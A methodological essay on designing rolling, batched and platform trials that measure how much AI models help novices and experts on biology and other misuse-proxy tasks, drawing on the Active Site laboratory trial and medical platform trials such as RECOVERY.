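# Adaptive and rolling designs for AI misuse uplift trials

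## What an uplift trial measures and why its result arrives late

In an AI misuse uplift trial, researchers recruit volunteers, randomly give some of them access to an AI model, and measure whether those people do better than the rest at a task that stands in for causing harm. The task might be writing a plan that experts grade, or doing laboratory work with harmless materials. The improvement due to the model is the "uplift". Companies that build the most capable models have made safety commitments that depend on it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, meaning help beyond what they could have found anyway.

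Uplift trials take months to prepare and run, and companies often release newer models before the results appear. Rolling and adaptive designs are meant to shorten the wait. A rolling trial keeps enrolling participants and adds new models as they come out. An adaptive trial lets its organisers change the design partway through, under rules they wrote down before it began.

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions that the model answers, is much quicker than an uplift trial, and anyone with access to a new model can rerun it. But it measures the model alone, and a model that answers correctly may still be of little use to somebody who does not know what to ask or cannot tell a good reply from a bad one.

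### Random assignment, arms and participants

When researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, any prior differences between the groups, including those nobody thought to measure, are due to chance. If researchers instead compared people who already use AI with people who do not, the users might be younger, keener or better at chemistry, and nobody could say how much of their success came from the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines that draws on medicine, economics and psychology, says researchers can conclude from a well-run trial that a given form of AI access caused a change of a certain size for the people, task and period in the study. Claims about other people or another model need further evidence.

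An arm is a group of participants given the same tools. The control arm usually has ordinary internet access without the AI model, as McCaslin and colleagues (2025) describe in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests. A real attacker would have a search engine too, so a control arm with nothing would exaggerate what the model adds. Choosing the control arm's tools has become harder as AI has spread into everyday software. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials or were running one, and found wide variation in what the control arm could use. Some teams allowed only basic search, while others supplied human experts or alternative software. Because of these differences, a model can show large uplift in one trial and little in another. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition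 in which the AI does the task alone, to show whether the human contributed anything or just passed on the model's output.

No one can recruit real attackers, so researchers choose stand-ins, and the choice decides which question the trial answers. A trial with novices tests whether a model can supply competence that a person lacks, while a trial with experts tests whether it can take someone further than their training already has. OpenAI's 2024 trial covered both, with 50 experts and 50 students, according to the survey of earlier work in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Gupta and colleagues also ran their own trial for Amazon, in which novices on the biological tasks needed at least one relevant college course and could not have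 finished a degree in the field.

The outcome can be a pass or fail, or a grade. In the Amazon trial, specialists who did not know which arm a plan came from scored it for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, and the trial confirmed material uplift in only the radiological domain. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue against reducing a trial to one yes-or-no verdict, and favor many measurements along the way and written observations of how people used the model. This gives a fuller picture but also gives researchers many results to choose from, which is a reason to name one main outcome in advance and treat the others as supporting detail.

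Researchers can easily hide each participant's arm from the graders, but hiding it from the participants is nearly impossible because they can see whether they are talking to a chatbot. Part of any measured effect may therefore come from what participants expect the AI to do for them.

### Three ways to state the same uplift

Take an invented trial with 40 people, 20 in each arm, and a task that each person either completes or does not.

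| | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 8 | 4 |
| Did not complete it | 12 | 16 |
| Completion rate | 40% | 20% |

Subtracting one rate from the other gives an uplift of 20 percentage points. Dividing them gives a risk ratio of 2.0, meaning people in the AI arm were twice as likely to finish. (In medicine, "risk" means the probability of any outcome, good or bad.) An odds ratio compares the number of successes per failure in each arm. The odds are 8/12, or 0.67, in the AI arm and 4/16, or 0.25, in the control arm, so the odds ratio is 2.67.

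All three numbers describe the same twelve successes, but they are easy to confuse. An odds ratio of 2.67 does not mean that the AI arm was 2.67 times as likely to succeed. A risk ratio of 2.0 could also describe a rise of one percentage point, from 1% to 2%.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, because it allows comparison between tasks with different scoring. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they propose treating that as a sign that the model has given people an ability they did not have. In a small trial, this result would occur too easily by chance. If only one participant succeeds and the model had no effect, that participant would still be in the AI arm half the time, making the ratio infinite.

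### Chance, power and pre-registration

In the invented trial, eight successes with the AI against four without it is not a statistically significant difference, even though the completion rate doubled. Suppose the model was useless, and the same twelve people would have succeeded whatever tools they had. Randomly splitting the 40 participants into two equal arms would still put eight or more of those twelve in the AI arm about 15% of the time. That is above the false-positive rate researchers commonly accept, which is a 5% probability of finding an effect when there is none.

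It was unlikely to do so. Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true completion rates were 40% and 20%, a trial with 20 people per arm would detect the difference roughly four times in ten, by the standard approximation. Detecting it nine times in ten would take about 88 people per arm. Finding, screening, training and supervising that many people is much of why uplift trials are slow.

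Methodologists disagree about whether false alarms or missed effects are the more serious error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the false-positive rate for new causal claims at 0.5%, on the grounds that false alarms set bad precedents in a young field. In the invented example, that would raise the requirement from 88 people per arm to about 154. Vaccaro and colleagues consider it worse to overlook a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm, so they keep the 5% rate and ask for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Their priority seems better for misuse, since a company can relax a safeguard that proves unnecessary. However, their example of an effect that matters is a fivefold increase, and a trial planned around that figure could easily miss a doubling.

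A team can also raise its false-positive rate unintentionally by measuring many things and reporting the one that came out well. Pre-registration guards against this by having the team file a dated record of its main outcome, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. Readers can later check the paper against that record. Because a protocol for a misuse trial may contain sensitive material, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep a registry with restricted access.

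### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran what was then the largest and longest trial of AI uplift for novices in a physical biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind AI chatbots.) The team enrolled 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. It gave them all a four-hour course in using chatbots, then randomly assigned 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm.

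Both arms had internet access. The AI arm also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, and gained newer models as they came out. The team blocked every AI tool it knew of on the control arm's computers, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks alone. They received safety training but no technical instruction. Assessors judged the results without knowing which arm each participant was in. Four people in the control arm admitted in an exit survey to getting occasional help from AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

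The pre-registered main outcome was completion of all three "core" tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a non-pathogenic virus. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) completed all three, a difference of minus 1.4 percentage points and a risk ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a model that cuts success to about a quarter as well as one that multiplies it by about two and a half. Active Site pointed out in its summary that when so few people succeed, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

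The separate tasks leaned the other way.

| Task | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants, though cell culture came close. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, the cell culture difference was significant (80% versus 63%). That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people after random assignment.

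Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with plausible values from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it carries less weight than the pre-registered one. A modest benefit is still the best reading of the trial as a whole. People in the AI arm also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

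A non-significant result can still be informative. Before the trial, biology experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI arm and 12% of the control arm would finish the core tasks, but the actual rates were much lower. The upper limit of about 2.6 also makes a fivefold effect very unlikely. A doubling remains possible, partly because far fewer participants finished than the planners had assumed, which left the trial underpowered.

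### From first session to publication

Luca Righetti of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, was one of the trial's two senior authors. He later wrote that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. The team had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit the participants. Data collection ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026.

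The laboratory work took about a quarter of the nearly eight months between the first session and publication, and almost six months passed after the final session. A faster laboratory phase would have shortened the delay only a little. Shortening the preparation or the time between the final session and the paper would have saved more.

By February 2026 the models in the trial were no longer the newest. The paper cites documentation from that month for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which no participant had used. The difference between generations probably matters, since *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. Anthropic's results on a virus-reconstruction exercise, listed by Vaccaro and colleagues, also suggest that uplift grew across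 its 2025 models, with ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not publish the number of participants, so some of that rise could be chance.

### The mismatch with release cycles

According to Righetti's essay for METR, a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

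This delay mattered little while models did worse than human experts on biology benchmarks, because a company could use the scores to help rule out serious risk without waiting for a trial. Models now score too high for that. Righetti cites OpenAI's o3, which by early 2025 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. High scores don't establish whether a novice could use the knowledge. Testing novices is the direct way to find out, but it is also the slowest method available.

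A team also cannot simply repeat the trial whenever a model changes, because each repetition needs new participants. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recalled reviewers asking for results on other models and said, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." People get better at using AI over time, so a second trial six months later measures more skilled users as well as a different model. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that requiring a full study at every release could freeze the evaluation process.

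### Three ways to shorten the wait

Three remedies each remove a different part of the delay. A standing panel is a pool of screened participants whom the organisers keep available, so that a trial can start without new recruitment. A protocol with a replaceable model settles the people, tasks and analysis once, so that the team can substitute a newer model without redesigning the trial. Interim analyses are planned looks at the results before the trial ends, with rules for what may follow, such as stopping early.

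Explicit proposals to use these methods in uplift trials are recent and few. Righetti recommends a trial about twice a year and mentions only in a footnote a "continuous" trial, in which recruitment never closes. Most of the method comes from medicine, where a platform trial can run for years under one protocol while treatments enter and leave. It needs some adapting for AI models, which can change during a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that even the medical guidelines for trials of AI tools assume a treatment that stays the same, and Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had seen developers alter a model mid-study without announcing it.

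## Choosing among single, repeated and continuous trials

A team that wants faster results has to choose among four main designs, which differ in how the test of one model relates to the test of the next.

| Design | When a model enters | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trials | At the start of its own trial | A new one for each model |
| Batched trials | Together with several others, about twice a year | One for each batch |
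| Continuous trial | On release, while recruitment stays open | People enrolled throughout the trial |
| Platform trial | Whenever the protocol allows, with rules for leaving early | One lasting arm that the models share |

The last two can overlap, since "continuous" only describes recruitment. A platform trial also has a control arm that the models share and a master protocol, the part of the written plan that stays the same whichever model the team tests.

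Separate trials are the easiest to interpret, because each compares one model with control participants who worked on the same tasks in the same weeks. But the team has to recruit a full control arm for every trial, even though control participants do much the same thing each time, attempting the task with a search engine.

### Righetti's twice-yearly pipeline

In his essay for METR, Righetti sympathizes with the view that a trial for every release is infeasible. He proposes testing models in batches instead, perhaps twice a year at first and more often later. Between batches, companies would keep running benchmarks on every new model, and the trials would show how far to trust the scores. Suppose a batch included one model with middling scores and one with high scores, and only the high-scoring model helped novices. A company could then worry less about its next model with middling scores.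 Each batch would supply only a few such comparisons, though, so it would take several rounds to learn much about the benchmarks.

Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer than funds, especially people who can run a trial's daily operations, and does not think money is the main obstacle. He compares the Active Site trial's $1.9 million cost with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two leading biology benchmarks. Models beat most benchmarks within months, and then somebody has to pay for a harder test.

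He adds that most of the cost is fixed, so once a team has recruited its participants, giving them another model is straightforward. This holds if everyone in the AI arm gets all the models, as in the Active Site trial. But that trial measured the combined effect of the leading models of the time and could not isolate the effect of any one model. A company deciding about its own model needs an arm in which people use only that model, and each extra arm requires dozens more participants.

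The proposal depends on companies being able to meaningfully reverse a release decision. If a company keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards when a later trial finds substantial uplift. Righetti thinks a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable in that case, provided misuse is unlikely. He says the argument fails if the company cannot roll the release back, if the stakes between trials are intolerably high, or if the next trial is too far away. A company cannot roll back the release of a model with downloadable weights, for example. Even with a closed model, the company needs safeguards ready to switch on. Righetti therefore wants companies to develop and test them before any trial shows a need, since the current filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build.

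Running trials twice a year may not meet his own condition. If trials began every January and July, a model released on a random date would wait an average of three months for the next one, and at most six. If that trial took as long as Active Site's did from first session to paper, results would come about eleven months after release on average. That is well beyond "a few months", so a twice-yearly schedule also needs much faster analysis and reporting.

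Some delay does have a benefit, because a trial on release day would miss later gains in what people can do with a model. Righetti points out that users may be slow to learn how to get the most from a model, and that other developers can take months to build tools that make it more useful.

Righetti says much less about his "continuous" trial. He writes that if a period required constant evidence, a team could keep recruiting participants and observe their performance as new models came out. He does not specify a control arm, a sample size or an analysis. The closest precedents for those are in medicine.

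### How platform trials add and drop arms

*Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes two designs that resemble batched and rolling trials. An umbrella trial tests several drugs at once for one disease, much as a batched trial tests several models on one task. A platform trial tests them "in an ongoing manner", much like a rolling trial.

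To add a drug, the organisers write a substudy, which sets out the objectives and analysis for that drug and takes the rest from the master protocol. Once the substudy opens, new patients can be randomly assigned to the new drug or to the existing arms. The organisers review each drug's results at a planned point and stop assigning people to it if it has not met a threshold they set in advance.

The best-known success is RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020 and was soon comparing four drugs with usual care, with about two patients on usual care for every one on a given drug. By early June more than 11,500 people had joined, at about 175 hospitals. On 5 June the investigators closed the arm for hydroxychloroquine, a popular drug, because they had found no benefit. On 16 June, less than three months after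 the first enrolment, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients on dexamethasone had died, against 25.7% of the 4,321 on usual care.

STAMPEDE, a trial in prostate cancer, used a similar structure but was much slower. It compared standard hormone therapy with several combinations that added other drugs. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) credits the trial's common control group and planned opportunities to drop arms with making it more efficient than separate trials. It opened in 2005 with five combinations. In 2011 the investigators closed the two that contained celecoxib, and later that year they added abiraterone. They reported the result for docetaxel, one of the original drugs, in 2015, nearly ten years after the trial opened. In 2017 they reported, from 1,917 men, that abiraterone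 prolonged survival. Adding abiraterone to a running trial avoided the work of setting up a new one, but the investigators still had to wait years for survival results.

PREVAIL II, a trial of the Ebola drug ZMapp, was more flexible than either. According to the FDA, the investigators planned to analyze the results after every two patients, once each group had at least 12. They could add new drugs, and any drug that worked could join or replace the standard care in the control arm. But the West African epidemic ended when they had enrolled 72 of a planned 200 people. Of those with known outcomes, 22% had died on ZMapp and 37% on standard care. The difference was promising but did not meet the trial's threshold for success.

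### What regulators mean by "adaptive"

The FDA's 2019 guidance, which is final, defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on accumulating data from people in the trial. "Prospectively planned" means that the organisers specify the possible changes before they compare the arms, and nearly always before the trial starts. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) has almost the same definition and adds that the changes follow from an interim analysis. This text comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which medicines regulators and companies agree common rules.

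E20 has been slow to become final. The council endorsed the draft in June 2025, and the FDA issued it for comment that September, marked as not for implementation. The only guideline to become final at the council's June 2026 meeting was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). The council scheduled its next meeting for 17 and 18 November 2026.

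E20 excludes design changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. Adding a model because a company has just released it therefore does not by itself make a trial adaptive in the regulators' sense, but dropping a model because its interim results look poor does. Adding a model on its release date does not favour lucky results, because the date is unrelated to how earlier participants performed. Dropping an arm because of its results can distort the final estimates, so the analysis has to allow for it. A team could avoid the hardest part of adaptive statistics by running a rolling trial that adds every major release and never acts on interim data.

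### What hospitals have and uplift trials lack

The RECOVERY trial enrolled roughly a thousand people a week because sick people were already arriving at hospitals. Uplift trials have no comparable group to draw on, so the team has to recruit every participant itself.

Open recruitment removes the wait for the next trial to begin, but every added model slows down the others unless the team can also recruit faster. For example, if a laboratory started ten new people a week and each stayed eight weeks, about 80 would be working there at any time. With one new model and a control arm, filling two arms of 75 would take 15 weeks, and the last person would finish eight weeks later, so the data would be complete 23 weeks after the model entered. If a second model shared the same flow of people, both results would take more than 30 weeks.

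Outcomes also arrive slowly. RECOVERY counted deaths within 28 days, which hospitals record routinely. Active Site's participants worked for eight weeks, and data collection lasted only two days longer, so nearly everyone must have started together. There would have been no final results to act on until everybody had almost finished. The draft of E20 warns that adaptive designs may be a poor choice in this situation, when people enrol quickly relative to the time it takes to measure the outcome. A written planning task that takes a day or two is a better candidate for an adaptive design, if graders can score the responses quickly enough.

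Medical trials can also use some people twice. The FDA accepts that, in some trials, a patient who finishes one substudy may join another after a washout period, in which the first drug leaves the body. A washout period would not work the same way in an uplift trial, because a novice who has learned to culture cells does not become a novice again.

Slow results also remain useful in medicine because the treatment stays the same. Doctors could prescribe abiraterone in 2017 exactly as the investigators had given it in 2011, but an uplift result that took six years would apply to a model nobody used any more.

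Dropping arms is less useful in uplift trials than in medical trials. Doctors want to find a treatment that works, so they lose little by abandoning one that looks weak. In a misuse trial, the most important finding is often that the model adds very little, because a company may rely on that finding to release the model with lighter safeguards. Supporting it requires a narrow confidence interval, and therefore more participants in the arm that looks weak.

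Some adaptive trials assign more people to whichever arm is doing best. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a guide from a network of researchers who run social and political experiments, simulates such a trial with a control group and eight treatments. The trial adjusted the share of people assigned to each arm after every 100 participants and stopped once one treatment had a 95% probability of being the best. When the best treatment succeeded 20% of the time and every other arm 10%, the trial needed 2,300 participants to find it. When the best treatment succeeded only 12% of the time, it needed 23,810. Current AI models may well be as similar to one another as the arms in the second simulation, and the largest laboratory trial of novices had 153 people, far fewer than either simulation needed.

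### How many people a shared control arm saves

A shared control arm carries over from medicine much more easily. A team testing four models might want 75 people on each side of every comparison, about the size of the Active Site trial. If the true completion rates were 40% with a model and 20% without, each comparison would have about 85% power at a 5% false-positive rate.

Four separate trials would need 4 × 150 = 600 people, half of them in control arms. A single trial that tested all four models at the same time against one shared control arm, with 75 people in each of the five arms, would need 375. Each model would still be compared with 75 control participants.

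The team can do slightly better by making the control arm larger than the others, because everyone in it contributes to all four comparisons. Let *m* be the number of people in each model arm and *c* the number in the control arm. If outcomes vary about equally in every arm, the variance of the estimated uplift (the square of its standard error) is proportional to

1/*m* + 1/*c*

With 75 people in each arm, this comes to 2/75, or 0.0267. If each model arm has *m* people and the control arm has twice as many, the sum becomes 1/*m* + 1/(2*m*), or 1.5/*m*, which equals 2/75 when *m* is 56.25. Rounding up gives 57 people in each model arm and 114 in the control arm, for a total of 342 and the same precision as before.

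Two is the best ratio for four models, and a short argument shows why. Suppose there are *k* models and the total number of people is fixed. Move one person out of each model arm and into the control arm, which then gains *k* people. The 1/*c* term falls by about *k*/*c*², while the 1/*m* term rises by about 1/*m*². The move improves precision as long as *k*/*c*² is larger than 1/*m*², and the gains stop when the two are equal:

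*k*/*c*² = 1/*m*², so *c* = √*k* × *m*

The control arm should therefore be √*k* times the size of each model arm. The trade magazine PharmTech (2026) reports the same ratio and basis in its account of the FDA's draft. RECOVERY had two patients on usual care for each patient on a given drug, which fits the rule for four drugs.

| Models tested together | Separate trials | Shared control, equal arms | Shared control, square-root rule |
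|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 225 | about 219 |
| 3 | 450 | 300 | about 280 |
| 4 | 600 | 375 | about 338 |
| 6 | 900 | 525 | about 446 |

Most of the saving comes from sharing a control arm. With four models, using the best ratio of control arm to model arm saves only another tenth. The rule is also approximate for pass-or-fail tasks, because completion rates near 50% vary more than rates near zero. If 40% of participants complete a task with a model and 20% without, the best control arm for four models would be about 1.6 times the size of each model arm.

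These totals assume that the models are tested at the same time. If four models came out one after another with no overlap, and the team compared each only with people who took part in the same weeks, it would need four full control arms and the total would return to 600. Reusing earlier control participants would avoid that but could bias the result, because people and tools change over time. *Bayesian integration G-formula for platform SMART designs allowing for adding new treatments* (Wang, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing debate among statisticians about whether to use earlier controls. A platform trial therefore saves participants most safely when the models' testing periods overlap.

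Adding a model also changes the best allocation ratio. The FDA gives the example of a trial that changes from √2:1:1 to √3:1:1:1 when a third drug enters. Under some schemes, the size of the control arm relative to each drug arm therefore changes during the trial, and a careless analysis can give wrong results even if it uses only people from the same weeks.

Pooling results across periods can make a useless model appear to lower the completion rate. In a hypothetical trial, 60 people use the model in spring and 60 are in the control arm, and 10% of each group finish the task. By summer, new recruits are more skilled, and 30% of each group finish. A second model has joined the trial by then, so only 30 new people use the first one, while the control arm gets another 60. Over both seasons, 24 of 120 control participants finish (20%), but only 15 of the 90 people with the first model do (about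 17%). The FDA's remedies are to compare the arms within each period and then combine the results, or to weight people by how likely they were to be assigned to their arm.

### False alarms across several models

Testing more models raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If a team tests four models in separate trials, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and none of the models has any effect, the probability that none of the trials produces a false alarm is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the probability of at least one is 18.5%.

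A shared control arm changes this because the four comparisons are no longer independent. Suppose the true completion rate is 20% in every arm. About 15 of the 75 control participants should finish, but about one time in twenty, nine or fewer will. All four models would then tend to look helpful even though none is. An unusually strong control arm would hide real uplift in all four comparisons.

Results from real uplift trials can be even more sensitive to a few participants' outcomes. In the Active Site trial, two fewer successes in the control arm would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to about 1.3, and two more would have lowered it to about 0.56. If the trial had compared four models, each in its own arm, with that same control arm, those two participants would have shifted all four risk ratios in the same direction.

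With five equal arms, the correlation between any two comparisons is 0.5. The chance of at least one false alarm falls from 18.5% to about 14%, because the errors tend to occur together, but the chance of two or more rises from 1.4% to about 4%. Several models showing uplift in the same trial is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, since all the results may come from one control arm that scored low by chance. If the control arm is twice the size of each model arm, the correlation drops to one third. The FDA gives this as a further reason to enlarge the control arm.

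The simplest protection is to divide the false-positive rate by the number of models and test each at 1.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but missed effects become more common. With 75 people per arm and true rates of 40% and 20%, power for each model would fall from about 85% to 67%. Restoring 85% power would take about 112 people per arm, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

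Whether a team should correct for multiple comparisons depends on what it intends to claim. If four companies each want to know whether to strengthen their own model's safeguards, they are asking separate questions, and nobody would correct for the other three if they had run separate trials. If the team wants to announce that "at least one current model" helps novices, it is picking the strongest of four results and should correct for that. For decisions about safeguards, where missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, an uncorrected 5% significance level seems reasonable, as long as the team reports all four results and says that they share a control arm.

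### When to use each design

A separate trial makes sense when a company has to decide about one model by a known date, especially if it plans to publish the weights, which it cannot undo. The trial then has to finish before release. A team running its first trial should also keep the design simple. The FDA warns that master protocols can delay the start of a trial, and its 2019 guidance warns that planning adaptations can too.

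For most other purposes, batches are the best starting point. They achieve nearly all of the possible reduction in participants, and each model is compared with control participants from the same weeks. The team can also improve its tasks between rounds. Batches work well when several important models come out within a few months of each other and their developers can still tighten safeguards afterwards, but they work badly if a model far more capable than the rest appears just after a round begins.

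Keeping a trial running continuously needs a justification, because staff and graders cost money between model releases and a laboratory costs more. The expense would make sense for short tasks with plenty of willing participants, or when models were improving so fast that waiting for the next batch was dangerous. For eight-week laboratory work with a few new participants a week, a continuous trial would probably be no faster than a well-organised batch.

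A platform trial is most useful when participants are scarce and the models overlap. The FDA singles out children's medicine and rare diseases as settings where recruitment is difficult and a shared control arm helps. The closest AI equivalent is a trial with teams of experts, whom Righetti expects to be much harder to recruit than novices. Such a trial needs competing companies to accept the same tasks and control arm, and an organiser they all trust with their unreleased models.

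## Recruiting and keeping a standing panel

Batched, continuous and platform trials all need people who can start work soon after a model comes out. A standing panel makes that possible because the team recruits, screens and trains members before the release. How often each member can take part depends mainly on how much they learn from one trial.

### From eligibility to assignment

The team first decides who may join, based on the kind of attacker the participants represent. According to Hong and colleagues, Active Site required participants to have no more than two weeks of laboratory experience, be available for the full eight weeks, and accept random assignment. The team also has to recheck panel members, because they can become ineligible over time. For example, an undergraduate who is a novice in March may have taken a laboratory course by September.

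Everyone should then complete safety training and a short course in using AI before random assignment, as in the Active Site trial, so that the arms start with the same preparation. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that somebody who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning. Panel members can finish the safety training well in advance, but they should repeat the AI course shortly before each trial because the tools will have changed.

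The panel has to be larger than the trial. Active Site calculated that it needed about 150 people and aimed for 160 to allow for dropouts. If only 60% of a panel's members could free up eight weeks at short notice, the panel would need about 270 members to fill 160 places. A one-day task would need a much smaller surplus.

The team can then stratify, which means sorting people into groups by some trait and randomly assigning them within each group, so that the arms end up with a similar mix. Practitioners suggested AI experience as the trait, but Active Site's data suggest that reasoning ability would work better. Each additional standard deviation on a nonverbal reasoning test was associated with 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 2.94). Self-reported AI experience and biology experience predicted almost nothing, with odds ratios of 1.05 and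 1.02, though the biology result may only reflect how little biology experience everyone had. Active Site gave the reasoning test at the end of its trial, but a team with a standing panel could give it once, at screening, and use the score in every later trial.

Pay has to be high enough to keep people without changing how they behave. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* warns that pay can attract people who care mainly about the money, and that too much can be coercive. A bonus for success would better reproduce a determined attacker's motivation, but Paskov and colleagues note that it also gives control participants a reason to cheat. For a panel, the safest arrangement is probably a small fee for staying available, plus an hourly rate and an attendance bonus that are the same in every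 arm.

### Novices serve once and experts can return

Active Site's rules allowed participants at most two weeks of laboratory experience at entry. Those who finished the trial had spent eight weeks in the laboratory, so none of them could have qualified for a repeat. A novice panel is therefore a waiting list, since each person can join only one such trial. Two 150-person trials a year would need 300 new novices annually. The panel saves the team time but does not reduce the number of people it needs. Former participants might still count as novices on an unrelated task, such as a cyber exercise, although they would have had more practice with AI than a newcomer.

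A trial's result can change as soon as participants make a second attempt. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a three-day bacterial protein-expression task, five with a chatbot and five with only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI arm and one in the control arm got through all three days. Those who failed could try again after brief advice from an expert, and the totals rose to four and three, shrinking the gap from two people to one. With ten participants this could easily be chance, and the advice may have helped more than the practice did. Still, practice should generally shrink the gap, because it leaves fewer people in the control arm who still need the AI's help.

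Experts are harder to replace. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues settled for law students because practising lawyers cost too much. But a specialist with ten years of experience learns little general skill from one more planning task, so the team can invite the same person back.

Experts on a standing panel may recognise a task from an earlier visit. They may remember their solution, have looked up the answer since, or have discussed it with a colleague on the panel. Even novices can find answers if the questions are public. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few participants found questions from two published benchmarks online. The team stopped collecting data on one benchmark early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. An expert panel needs unpublished tasks and a new version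 for every visit.

A standing panel also needs planned turnover, which labour-force surveys already use. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, interviews the people at an address for four months, pauses for eight, interviews them for four more and then replaces them. Three quarters of the addresses in any month were also in the previous month's sample, which makes changes easier to measure. Repeated interviews still affect the answers, and people in their first month have long reported higher unemployment than people in later months. Statisticians can detect this because every month's sample includes newcomers.

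An expert panel could copy the pattern on a longer timescale. Each member might work in two rounds, rest for one and return for a last one, with new members joining every round. The rest reduces fatigue and lets people forget details, though they won't forget a whole technique. The team can also check for practice effects by comparing returning and new members in the control arm. If returning members score well above new ones, practice is a likely reason, although people who choose to return may also be more able or more interested.

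### Using each person once or twice

Because panel members return, each person can do one task with the AI and a similar one without it. The team then compares each person's two results, so differences in ability between people mostly cancel out.

Suppose scores have variance σ² in both conditions, and ρ is the correlation between one person's two scores. If *N* people each take part once, half in each arm, the variance of the estimated uplift is

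2σ²/*N* + 2σ²/*N* = 4σ²/*N*

If *N* people each work under both conditions, the difference between one person's two scores has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Averaging over everyone gives

2σ²(1 − ρ)/*N*

For equal precision, the second design therefore needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as the first.

| Correlation between a person's scores | People needed, if the once-each design needs 150 | Task sessions needed |
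|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 76 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 30 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs a quarter as many people and half as many sessions. When planning its trial, Active Site assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success at cell culture and success at virus production. At that value, 45 people would be enough instead of 150.

The formula suits graded tasks better than pass-or-fail ones. On a pass-or-fail task, only people who pass in one condition and fail in the other show a difference between them. If about 6% of people succeed, as with Active Site's core tasks, nearly everyone would fail in both conditions.

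Zhang and colleagues used both designs side by side. Ten people without science or engineering backgrounds answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between AI and no AI from one question to the next. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one long coding task each, either with or without AI. Across both groups, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The published figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is actually an odds ratio.

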